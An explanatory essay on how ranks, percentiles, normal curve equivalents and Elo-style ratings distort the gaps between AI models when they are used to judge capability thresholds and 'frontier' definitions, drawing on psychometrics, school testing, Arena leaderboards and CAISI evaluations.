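# How Rank and Percentile Scores Distort Capability Thresholds in AI Governance

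## What are rank, percentile and Elo scores, and what do capability thresholds do?

Many AI model scores are comparative. Leaderboards rank models, companies report that a model did better on some exam than a given share of human experts, and voting sites turn large numbers of head-to-head contests into ratings. AI companies and governments have also begun to attach safety duties to models whose abilities pass a certain threshold, or to models at the "frontier", a loose name for the most capable class. People sometimes use a comparative score to judge how near a model is to such a threshold. How well this works depends on the type of score, because ranks, percentiles and ratings reflect the distance between two models differently.

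On the website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On 18 November 2026, its table ranked a model from the Chinese company Z.ai 36th and one from SpaceXAI 40th, though both had a score of 1475. The site rounds scores to whole numbers, so the two were at most a point apart. Their margins of error were four and five points, so the scores don't show which is better. Yet a rule that defined "frontier" as the top 38 models would include the Z.ai model but exclude the SpaceXAI one.

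No sensible official would decide this from the leaderboard alone, because Arena (2026) presents it under the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and skill at chat is not what worries governments. But officials do face the decision. Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that in July 2026 the US government was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release, but had not settled what counts as a frontier model. Lawmakers face the same problem. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts needless regulation on fairly harmless models. A definition can also be too narrow and miss some of the models that prompted the rules.

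### The basic scores

A raw score is the number or share of a test's questions that a model gets right. A rank is a model's place in an order, and it doesn't show the size of the gaps between models. A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scores below a given result. The comparison group, which psychometricians call a "norm group", is a chosen set of people or models, such as doctoral students in biology or last year's models. The same raw score can have very different percentiles in those two groups.

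A win rate is the share of head-to-head contests that a model wins, against one opponent or a whole field. An Elo rating, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, puts these results on a log-odds scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By convention, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Analysts commonly use a statistical model called the Bradley-Terry model to estimate ratings from pairwise comparisons, such as votes.

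The table below shows all of these for five invented models. The models and 200 human experts took the same 100-question test, and many of the experts scored close to 70. The other four models also each competed against Cedar, the middle one, in a long series of contests.

| Model | Raw score (of 100) | Rank | Percentile among the experts | Win rate against Cedar | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
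| Alder | 90 | 1 | 99 | 91% | 1900 |
| Birch | 72 | 2 | 66 | 53% | 1521 |
| Cedar | 70 | 3 | 50 | (even) | 1500 |
| Damson | 68 | 4 | 34 | 47% | 1479 |
| Elm | 50 | 5 | 1 | 9% | 1100 |

Alder leads Birch by 18 questions, and Birch leads Damson by 4. Ranks, percentiles and Elo ratings all change the relative size of these two gaps, even when calculated correctly. In ranks, the first gap is smaller than the second, at one place against two. In percentiles, the gaps are nearly equal, at 33 points and 32, because the experts' scores cluster around 70, where two more right answers move a model past 32 people. The first gap is four and a half times the second in questions, but nine times in Elo ratings (379 points against 42).

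The same conversion applies to the real leaderboard if its points follow the usual Elo convention. A one-point lead then corresponds to winning about 50.1% of contests, which is practically a coin toss. The model in first place on 18 November, with 1526 points, would beat the one in 36th only about 57% of the time, a much smaller advantage than a gap of 35 places suggests.

### Ordinal and interval scales

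Raw scores can distort differences in ability too, because each additional right answer need not represent the same increase in ability. If the last few questions are the hard ones, going from 88 right answers to 90 may take far more skill than going from 48 to 50. So before anyone can say that a score distorts differences in ability, they need to explain which kinds of scores have meaningful differences between them.

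The standard vocabulary for measurement scales comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, using Stevens's loudness scale as its test case, and ended about as divided as it began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that there are several kinds of measurement. A scale's kind depends on which changes to its numbers would leave them just as useful.

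Stevens called the numbers on football shirts a nominal scale because they are only labels, and they would identify players just as well if any two were swapped. Mineral hardness is measured on an ordinal scale, where only the order of scores has meaning. An ordinal scale remains valid under any order-preserving transform, which keeps every score in the same order but may change the gaps between them. Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit is measured on an interval scale, where equal differences mean equal amounts everywhere but the zero is a convention. Length and weight are measured on ratio scales, which also have a true zero.

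Stevens suggested squaring the scores as a quick test of whether the gaps between them mean anything definite. Squaring every raw score in the table, including the experts', leaves the ranks and percentiles unchanged but alters the relative sizes of the gaps. Cedar began 20 questions below Alder and 20 above Elm, but after squaring it is 3,200 below Alder and 2,400 above Elm. If the squared scores would serve just as well as the originals, the original gaps had no definite meaning. Ranks and percentiles stay the same under any order-preserving transform because they depend only on the order of the scores, which is also why they are poor guides to distance.

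Stevens concluded from this that medians and percentiles suit ordinal data, but means and standard deviations need an interval scale. Stevens conceded that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal, and that averaging them often gave fruitful results. The averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Stevens also objected to the common practice of calculating percentiles by interpolating within a band of scores, which assumes that the scale is even between the band's ends.

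Ranks are ordinal. Equal steps in percentile represent equal numbers of people, not necessarily equal amounts of ability. Raw scores are best treated as ordinal until someone shows that the questions are evenly spaced in difficulty. One way to get beyond ordinal scores is item response theory (IRT), a family of models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Elo ratings have a better claim to being an interval scale than ranks or percentiles do, because a given lead means the same odds of winning anywhere on the leaderboard and the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. But Elo ratings cannot show whether equal odds of winning a vote amount to equal steps in a capability that matters for safety.

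Frederic Lord, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, disputed the rule with a story. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a Professor X teaches students that nobody may add up test scores, but secretly averages them behind a locked door. After a breakdown, the professor retires and sells football shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team complains that its numbers are too low, and a statistician averages them anyway. The numbers in the machine average 54.3 and the freshmen's 1,600 average 50.3, a shortfall that a fair draw would produce less than one time in a hundred. The professor protests that these are not even ordinal numbers, and the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." Professor X then draws a billion new samples as a check, and only two have averages that far from the machine's.

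The statistician is right about the question the freshmen asked, which was whether someone had tampered with the machine. That question is about the numbers themselves, so an average can answer it. The same average could not show that freshmen are worse at football. One can compute any statistic on any numbers, but the dispute is over what the result means, and Lord's story doesn't undermine Stevens's advice to be careful with conclusions. Later statisticians have mostly objected to treating Stevens's rule as binding. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software had revived Stevens's types as a guide without answering the old criticisms.

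An analyst can average each AI model's ranks over ten benchmarks to see which models tend to finish near the top. Claiming that one model is twice as far ahead as another requires a further argument about the spacing of the scores, which averaging ranks does not provide.

### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

Even a scale with perfectly even spacing can fail to show what a model can do, which is what an official most needs to know. Popham explains in *Popham on the Types of Test* that norm-referenced measurement compares a student's result with those of an earlier group who took the same examination, while criterion-referenced measurement compares it with a standard of performance fixed beforehand. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, trace the criterion-referenced approach to the psychologist Robert Glaser, who in 1963 proposed placing achievement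 on a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance.

A student's percentile can stay the same while their ability improves. ACER's *Percentile rankings*, a guide for schools from an Australian testing body, describes a child at the 50th percentile in mathematics in year 2 and again in year 3. The child's percentile has not moved because everyone, including the child, has learned a year's worth of mathematics. A teacher could not use that percentile to find out whether the child can do long division.

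Safety rules outside AI are often criterion-referenced. American law, for example, limits lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses this example in discussing thresholds for AI. Whether a toy passes does not depend on how much lead other toys contain. If every toy on the market exceeded the limit, the one with the least lead would rank first and still be illegal.

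"Frontier", on the other hand, is norm-referenced in its ordinary sense. Bommasani and colleagues define frontier models as the most capable of all foundation models (general-purpose models that can power many applications), and their examples from March 2025 include QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. QwQ-32B ranked 253rd of 427 on Arena's list of 22 November 2026. The model can still do everything it could do in March 2025, so if it was dangerous then, its lower rank has not made it safer, though a newer model may well have made it less important to watch.

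Someone has to choose the pass mark on a criterion-referenced scale, too. *Setting Standards*, an article on educational testing, treats building a test and setting a standard as separate problems that people often confuse. A test might show reliably which steps of a cyberattack a model can complete, but somebody would still have to judge how many steps are too many.

### Thresholds and who sets them

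Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework or law requires new safeguards. AI companies write most of the detailed ones in their own safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these as "if-then commitments", in which a model reaching a predefined level triggers a set response. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or because it had set off an early warning. Laws increasingly require such frameworks, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that the thresholds differ a good deal between companies and often depend on private tests.

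Legislators and governments have more often used a compute threshold, which imposes duties when the computation used to train a model exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number before training begins, but can't test the model until it exists. A frontier designation is a decision that a model belongs to the most capable class and so falls under special rules. Lawmakers can write the criteria into a statute or leave the judgement to an official.

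Many capability thresholds are criterion-referenced, at least on paper. One of OpenAI's, for example, covers models that can automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target, without reference to a comparison group. But a rule-maker can also set a threshold at the measured performance of a named reference model. And even when a threshold's wording avoids comparison, an evaluator may well use a model's percentile among experts as evidence of whether the model meets it.

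Thresholds also make small errors matter. Risk mostly varies continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, but a threshold divides it into two categories. Misjudging a model's distance from the threshold does little harm when the model is far from it, but when the model is close, the error may decide which side it is judged to be on.

Compared with raw scores, the ranks and percentiles in the invented table enlarge the small gaps around Cedar, but the Elo ratings make those gaps look smaller relative to the distance to Alder or Elm. This gives some reason to doubt the common claim that all three exaggerate differences in the middle of the field, though invented figures prove nothing about real leaderboards. Distortion does not always change a decision, because a score can be badly wrong about distance and still put every model on the correct side of a threshold. That may be good enough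 for an official who only has to say yes or no, but not for a developer who wants to know how much room is left before new safeguards have to be ready.

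## Why does a percentile exaggerate differences where scores are crowded?

A model's percentile is the share of people it outscores, so gaining a point raises it more where many people have nearly the same score. That is why two more right answers raised the percentile of Cedar, the middle model in the earlier table, so much. At higher scores, which few experts reached, the same gain would have moved a model past hardly anyone.

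### The percentile curve and its slope

Write F(x) for the share of the comparison group that scores below x, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution. The percentile of a score x is 100 × F(x). As x goes up, the percentile rises at a rate of 100 × f(x), where f(x) is the density: the share of the group per point of score around x. So for a small gain:

change in percentile ≈ 100 × density × change in score

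This holds for any distribution of scores. If scores were spread evenly from lowest to highest, percentiles would keep all the gaps in proportion. Real scores cluster, so percentiles widen the gaps where scores are crowded and, because the scale has only 100 points, shrink them where scores are sparse.

Textbooks usually work this out for a bell curve, or normal distribution, with scores in standard deviations, the common unit of spread. About two thirds of the group score within one standard deviation of the mean. The density of scores is 0.399 per standard deviation at the mean. At a distance of z standard deviations, that figure is multiplied by e^(−z²/2), so the density two standard deviations out is about a seventh of the density at the mean.

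| Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile | Percentile points per standard deviation | Percentile after a gain of 0.1 | Range for an error of ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 39.9 | 54 | 42 to 58 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 24.2 | 86.4 | 78.8 to 88.5 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 5.4 | 98.2 | 96.4 to 98.6 |
| 3 | 99.87 | 0.4 | 99.90 | 99.74 to 99.93 |

A gain of 0.1 standard deviations is worth four percentile points near the mean but only half a point at two standard deviations above it. Converting to percentiles scales the error by the same factor. If two models near the mean differ by four percentile points, with an error of about eight points either way, the gap could easily be chance. Quoting the four points alone hides this uncertainty. The tail poses the opposite risk, because both the gap and the error look tiny there. A model can then seem level with its neighbours and precisely measured when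 it may be neither.

If scores are normally distributed, going from the 50th percentile to the 90th takes 1.28 standard deviations, from the 90th to the 99th takes 1.04, and from the 99th to the 99.9th takes 0.76. If a developer has to add safeguards once a model reaches the 99th percentile among experts, and its current model has climbed from the 50th to the 90th, the model has covered 82% of the distance in percentile points (40 of 49) but only 55% in standard deviations. Forecasting the crossing by extending a line of past percentiles would mislead for the same reason.

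On a school test, the same margin of error covers more percentiles near the middle, where scores are crowded, than in the tail. NWEA's *Default Cut Scores for MAP Growth Mathematics and Reading Assessments* (2025) sets default pass marks for an American school test whose scale comes from item response theory. In third-grade mathematics, the mark for "Proficient" is 205, at the 64th percentile, and the mark for "Advanced" is 218, at the 87th. Both marks have a margin of error of seven points either way. That margin covers the 47th to the 78th percentile around the lower mark, but only the 76th to the 94th around the higher one. NWEA makes an easy mistake when it writes that one point makes a larger percentile difference in the tail than near the middle, since its own figures show the opposite.

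Percentiles also shrink differences where scores are sparse, which can make people seem to agree more than they do. In eighth-grade mathematics, the states' own marks for "Proficient" range over 40 percentile points, but their marks for "Advanced" range over only 15. Much of the apparent agreement on "Advanced" may come from the scale. The typical "Proficient" mark is at the 73rd percentile and the typical "Advanced" mark is at the 91st, where a bell curve is only about half as dense. A panel of experts choosing an AI threshold in percentiles could seem to agree for the same reason.

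### When the crowd is at the top

Percentiles exaggerate differences most where scores are most crowded. On a bell curve that is the middle, which is where the effect is usually described. deevybee (2011) gives the standard example in *A short nerdy post about use of percentiles in statistical analyses*: the 1st and 10th percentiles are 1.04 standard deviations apart and the 41st and 50th only 0.23, yet both gaps are nine percentile points. If scores are distributed differently, the exaggeration may be greatest elsewhere.

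Ten hypothetical models take a 100-question benchmark that has become fairly easy for most of them. These ten models are also the comparison group for the percentiles.

| Model | Score | Percentile | Points to the next model up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | – |
| B | 94 | 80 | 1 |
| C | 93 | 70 | 1 |
| D | 92 | 60 | 1 |
| E | 91 | 50 | 1 |
| F | 89 | 40 | 2 |
| G | 86 | 30 | 3 |
| H | 82 | 20 | 4 |
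| I | 75 | 10 | 7 |
| J | 60 | 0 | 15 |

Each step up the table adds ten percentile points, which takes one more right answer at the top and fifteen at the bottom. Model C would fall from the 70th percentile to the 50th if it got two more questions wrong, while model I could get fourteen more wrong and stay at the same percentile. The gaps at the top of this table are the most inflated, so someone who had learned that percentiles exaggerate differences in the middle would trust the wrong ones.

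Such crowding is common in real tests. In *Descriptive Statistics for Modern Test Score Distributions*, Ho and Yu collected 504 sets of results from American state tests taken in 2010 and 2011, including 174 sets of raw scores. All 174 were skewed, with pupils bunched towards the high end and a longer tail of low scores. The tests were easy for the pupils who took them. Even on the hardest test, the average pupil got 55% of the marks. Benchmark scores also bunch towards the high end as models improve, because nearly all models become able to answer questions that once separated them.

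When scores are crowded enough, different percentiles can correspond to the same score. On some of the New York and Texas tests, more than a tenth of the pupils shared the top score. Schools often admit pupils to gifted programmes at the 90th, 95th or 96th percentile, and Ho and Yu point out that all three are the same score on those tests. A school that raised its cutoff from the 90th percentile to the 96th, measured among the state's own pupils, would admit the same pupils.

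Raw points can be uneven too. If the last few questions are the hard ones, models A and B could be further apart in ability than their raw scores suggest, and the percentile would partly correct for that. The state tests illustrate how large this effect could be. Most states convert raw scores to a scale based on item response theory, and in eight states the difference on that scale between a perfect paper and one with a single mistake could exceed a whole standard deviation. In three it could exceed two. But Ho and Yu also explain that some scoring methods have no natural value for a perfect paper, so testers choose one by judgement or a rule of thumb, and part of the gap may be an artefact of that choice. Percentiles therefore exaggerate differences in raw points at the top of the table, but whether they exaggerate differences in ability depends on the questions, which percentiles contain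 no information about.

### Averages and differences of percentiles

Uneven steps matter most when someone does arithmetic with them. *Summarizing Change in Test Scores* (Russell, 2000) begins with five sprinters who finish in 10.2, 10.3, 10.5, 11.2 and 12.4 seconds. Their average rank is third, which corresponds to a time of 10.5 seconds, but their average time is 10.9 seconds. The average rank makes the group look faster than it was because the last sprinter's rank doesn't reflect how far behind they were.

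Percentiles do the same to pupils. Russell takes ten third-graders with these results on a language test:

| Pupil | Standard score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 1 |
| 2 | 143 | 3 |
| 3 | 151 | 10 |
| 4 | 161 | 24 |
| 5 | 164 | 30 |
| 6 | 165 | 32 |
| 7 | 167 | 36 |
| 8 | 169 | 40 |
| 9 | 172 | 46 |
| 10 | 174 | 50 |
| Average | 159.3 | 27.2 |

The average percentile is 27.2, but a pupil who scored 159.3 would be at about the 21st percentile. The six-point discrepancy comes from the weakest pupils. The first two are 16 score points apart but only two percentile points apart, while the last two are two score points apart and four percentile points apart. The average percentile therefore barely reflects how badly the first pupil did.

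In a group of strong performers the error goes the other way. Suppose an AI model is at the 50th percentile among experts on one test and at the 99.9th on another. The average percentile is 75. If both groups of experts are bell-shaped, the average in standard deviations is 1.55, which is the 94th percentile. (An official worried about the second skill would be wise to ignore both averages.)

Subtracting percentiles has the same flaw. On the test that Russell uses, a third-grader has to gain seven points to go from the 10th percentile to the 20th but only four to go from the 50th to the 60th. The school-management company Edison Schools reported in 1999 that its students were gaining more than five percentiles a year on average. On a bell curve, five percentiles is 0.13 standard deviations for a student who starts at the 50th and 0.36 for one who starts at the 5th, so the same reported gain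 could reflect quite different amounts of learning. Expressing such gains as percentages is worse. A school that goes from the 20th percentile to the 25th improves by 25% and one that goes from the 50th to the 55th by 10%, though both gain five percentiles, and neither percentage is meaningful because percentiles have no true zero.

Russell recommends averaging the scores behind the percentiles, then converting the result to a percentile. deevybee likewise advises researchers to compare groups using scores rather than percentiles, and shows why with a simulation of 100 reading scores, half of them drawn from a group whose average is 0.4 standard deviations lower. A standard test of the difference between the groups gives different results for the scores and their percentiles, although each percentile is only a conversion of a score. The conversion flattens the bell curve into a rectangle.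 When a reader objected that such tests work well on data that are not bell-shaped, deevybee agreed that this was no great worry if the data were like that to begin with, but saw no sense in deliberately deforming bell-shaped data, which makes real differences harder to detect.

### Normal curve equivalents

When only percentiles are available, American educators can convert them to normal curve equivalents (NCEs), a scale that the RMC Research Corporation devised for the US Department of Education. An NCE is 50 plus 21.06 times the number of standard deviations from the mean at which the percentile would fall on a bell curve. The multiplier makes NCEs and percentiles equal at 1, 50 and 99, but they differ between those points. The 90th percentile, for example, is an NCE of 77.

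The NCE scale makes the steps even, provided the scores follow a bell curve. Going from the 10th percentile to the 20th is a gain of 9.3 NCEs, and going from the 50th to the 60th is a gain of 5.3, which is almost exactly the ratio of seven points to four on Russell's language test. The ten pupils' NCEs average 33.3, which converts back to the 21st percentile, the same result as averaging their scores. Analysts can reasonably average and subtract NCEs for a test like this one. The scale works less well for exceptional results, because the formula puts the 99.9th percentile at 115 and the scale is meant to stop at 99.

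NCEs do not correct the distortion on the ten-model benchmark. A bell curve has no 0th percentile, so the conversion needs a small adjustment, and a common one adds half a model to the number each model beat. This puts Model A at the 95th percentile and B at the 85th, with NCEs of 85 and 72. Models I and J have NCEs of 28 and 15. Both gaps are 13 NCEs, though one is a difference of one question and the other of fifteen. Model A would also have an NCE of 85 if it had led the field by thirty questions. The conversion starts from percentiles, which contain only order, and gets its even spacing from the bell curve the analyst assumed. Squaring every score would therefore leave the NCEs unchanged, just as it left the percentiles unchanged in Stevens's test.

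Test scores usually don't follow a bell curve. *Impact of Rank-Based Normalizing Transformations on the Accuracy of Test Scores* (Solomon and Sawilowsky, 2009) cites Theodore Micceri's survey of 440 sets of real scores from education and psychology. Only 19 came close to a bell curve, and none of those came from achievement tests. Solomon and Sawilowsky tested four formulas that turn ranks into bell-curve scores, drawing samples of between 5 and 1,000 scores from eight real sets of results, 10,000 times for each size. All four formulas got the average right but missed the intended spread by varying amounts. The most accurate was Rankit, which counts each score as half below itself. All four were less accurate with small samples and with lopsided scores, and a leaderboard of ten models bunched near the top is both small and lopsided.

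Forcing scores into a bell curve can still be useful. When Ho and Yu did this to pupils' results from a large eastern state, one year's scores predicted the next year's better, with the correlation in their example rising from 0.64 to 0.75. They also rated schools by how far pupils exceeded the prediction, using both the original and the reshaped scores. The two ratings were very similar overall, with correlations of 0.96 or higher, but in the youngest cohort the reshaping alone moved a tenth of the schools by more than 13 percentile places.

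### The defence of percentiles

Some neuropsychologists, who test patients for signs of brain injury or disease, would rather not use percentiles, and one of them, Bowman, argued in 2002 that they have no place in interpreting test scores. A patient at the 25th percentile has an ordinary score of 90 on an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, but the percentile makes the patient sound impaired. A court that misunderstood it might award damages for an injury that never happened.

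Crawford, in *Percentile rank confidence limits reflecting measurement error for the WAIS-III an WISC-IV*, recommends giving percentiles a central role alongside the usual scores. Clinicians often need to know how unusual a result is among healthy people. A percentile gives this directly, while interpreting an IQ of 90 requires remembering the mean, the standard deviation and the shape of the curve. Crawford also offers software that expresses the margin of error in percentiles. Around an IQ of 100, a margin of six points either way runs from the 34th percentile to the 66th, but around 130 it runs only from about the 95th to the 99th. Percentiles therefore make the higher score look more precise even though the margin in IQ points is the same, which is a good reason to follow Crawford's advice and report both scales.

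Education researchers use percentiles in another safe way. They often describe a teaching programme's effect by how far it would have moved a pupil who started at the 50th percentile. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations becomes a gain of about five percentile points. Although percentile steps are uneven, this doesn't distort comparisons between programmes much, because they all use the same starting point. A pupil at the 98th percentile, however, would gain less than one point from the same teaching.

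Bowman and Crawford both have a point because they are arguing about different uses of percentiles, which measure rarity well but distance poorly. Neuropsychologists still vary in practice, and Willems, Slama and colleagues (2025), in *The interpretation and communication neuropsychological test scores*, report that there was no agreed cut-off for calling a score abnormal. The recommendations from their consensus conference include a decision tree for choosing between percentiles and standard deviations based on the features of the comparison group.

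A percentile should depend partly on how the group's scores are distributed, as the ten models show. Model A, with 95, beat every other model on the list, and counting the models below it shows this without assuming any curve. The ten scores average 85.7 with a standard deviation of about 10.4, so model A is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean. If we assumed a bell curve instead, that would put it at the 82nd percentile, with nearly a fifth of the models ahead of it.

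## Do Elo ratings distort in the same way?

Elo ratings distort in the opposite way to percentiles, which widen the gaps between models where many have similar scores. The gap between two Elo ratings depends on how often one model beats the other. Compared with win rates, Elo ratings keep the gaps between nearly equal models small and stretch the gaps between very unequal ones.

### The Elo formula

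If one model's rating is d points above another's, its expected score against that opponent is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The expected score is the chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, 100 points gives 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 90.9%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 gives about 99%.

One list on Arena gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 1506, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 a score of 1500 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B a score of 1306. Under the Elo formula, Fable 5 would beat Muse Spark in 50.9% of contests and Granite in 76%. The small model would therefore win about one contest in four against one of the strongest models on the site.

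### What one percentage point is worth

Turning the formula round gives the rating lead that corresponds to a win rate p:

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Near a win rate of p, written as a fraction, one more percentage point corresponds to about 1.74 / (p × (1 − p)) more rating points. The divisor is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero at either end, so a percentage point corresponds to the fewest rating points in an even contest.

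| Win rate | Rating lead | Rating points per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7 |
| 75% | 191 | 9 |
| 90% | 382 | 19 |
| 95% | 512 | 37 |
| 99% | 798 | 175 |

Going from a 50% to a 51% win rate adds 7 points to the rating lead, and going from 98% to 99% adds 122. No finite lead gives a 100% win rate.

A win rate against one fixed opponent behaves much like a percentile. The curve that converts ratings to win rates is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, nearly the same shape as the curve that converts bell-curve scores to percentiles. Converting win rates to ratings undoes that flattening, much as normal curve equivalents do for percentiles. So ratings "stretch" the extremes relative to win rates, but it would be just as accurate to say that win rates compress the extremes relative to ratings.

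The stretching is mild on a chat leaderboard because few of the contests are very one-sided. Ratings on the Arena list run from 1506 down to 1274, so the top model's win rate rises only from 50% against an equally rated opponent to 79% against the lowest-rated model. One percentage point of win rate corresponds to 7 rating points near 50% and about 10 near 79%. The stretching is much larger for benchmarks on which models get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

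Win rates exaggerate differences between models rated close to the opponent the evaluator picks, and shrink differences between models rated far from it. Fable 5 is 31 points above Z.ai's GLM-5.3-flash on the same list and would beat it 54.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points better than even. If both models instead played an opponent 500 points weaker than GLM-5.3-flash, their win rates would be about 95.5% and 94.7%, less than one percentage point apart, even though the rating gap is the same.

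Ranks enlarge small gaps more crudely, as Arena's table of 18 November showed, and chance in the voting can reorder neighbours.

Elo ratings therefore do not exaggerate differences in the middle, contrary to the common claim that they do so along with ranks and percentiles. Win rates do exaggerate differences between near-equals, and ranks exaggerate differences wherever ratings are crowded, whether or not that is in the middle.

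News coverage tends to use the ranks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, and had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its text ranking. "Ahead" would be accurate whether the gap was one point or a hundred, but a one-point gap would be weak evidence for the headline's claim.

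### How analysts estimate the ratings

Chess federations update ratings after each game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. When two players rated 1500 meet and K is 32, a common choice, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A player rated 400 points higher than the opponent gains only 3 points by winning but drops 29 by losing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a larger K makes ratings follow real changes in skill faster but also makes them noisier.

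Under this method the order of the games affects the result. Suppose models A and B both start at 1500 and play each other twice, winning one game each. If A wins first, the ratings become 1516 and 1484. B then gains slightly more than 16 points for its win, because the win was less expected, and finishes three points ahead. If B had won first, A would finish ahead. Giving later games more influence makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their present strength. But, as Roland Daynauth of the University of Michigan points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once.

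The Bradley-Terry model uses all the contests together and ignores their order. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Multiplying these strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale. In late 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that the site, now called Arena, was switching from chess-style updating to this model. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, also adopted it because chess-style ratings can be sensitive to the order of comparisons.

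Ratings fitted to all results at once may not match each result exactly. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 contests, and B beats C in 60 of 100. Each result alone implies a gap of 70 points, which puts A 140 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. If A instead beats C in 75 of 100, no set of ratings can match all three results. The best fit widens both of the smaller gaps to 86 points, and predicts that A will beat B 62% of the time, B will beat C 62% of the time, and A will beat C 73% of the time. Because gaps add up, a leaderboard can also rate two models that have never been compared directly, provided a chain of opponents connects them.

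An undefeated model has no finite best-fitting rating, because raising its rating always improves the fit. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) keeps ratings finite by adding a small penalty on large strengths. An undefeated model's rating then depends in part on the size of that penalty, so a huge lead at the top of a table may partly reflect a setting the analyst chose.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley-Terry with chess-style Elo on 244,978 Chatbot Arena contests between 57 models. When one model mostly beat a second and the second mostly beat a third, Bradley-Terry's final table kept the three in order for 77% of such trios and Elo's for 68%. But Elo was better at predicting held-back contests, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.90 out of 1 against 0.82. The researchers attribute Bradley-Terry's lower score partly to models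 with lopsided records, whose strength they think it overestimates. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This explanation is doubtful, because winning about three contests in four is hardly lopsided enough to cause the statistical problem they cite.

### Elo-style ratings without contests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, publishes ratings on the Elo scale although its models never meet. Each model attempts benchmark tasks, and the task takes the place of the opponent. CAISI uses the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model. Model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is:

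P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the task's difficulty in place of the second model's strength. "One-parameter" means that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a given advantage in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task, whether a school mathematics problem or a cyberattack.

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It rated V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, each with a margin of error of 28 points (CAISI, 2026). CAISI explains that a model rated 200 points higher has about three times the odds of solving a given task. The exact figure is the square root of ten, or about 3.16, the same as on the chess scale. The 460-point gap therefore gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds (10^(460/400)).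 If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about 40 points, and the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18.

Multiplying the odds of success by fourteen multiplies the probability by a smaller factor, which depends on the starting probability. If V4 solves a task half the time, the statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 will solve it 93% of the time. The prediction is 99% for a task that V4 solves 90% of the time, and 61% for one that V4 solves 10% of the time. Journalists can easily confuse odds with probability. A caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points on CAISI's scale as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which is impossible for any task that the weaker model already solves more than a tenth of the time.

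An aggregate rating can also hide which tasks account for the gap between two models. V4 outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science, but its rating was 199 points lower. CAISI (2025) reported a percentage for each benchmark and no combined rating when it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Readers could see each result but had to weigh the results themselves.

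### Why single benchmarks imply smaller gaps

The inverted Elo formula can turn each pair of benchmark scores into a rating gap, which is 174 times the difference between their log-odds. These are the gaps for GPT-5.5 and V4.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Implied gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 287 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 262 |
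| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 258 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 246 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 170 |
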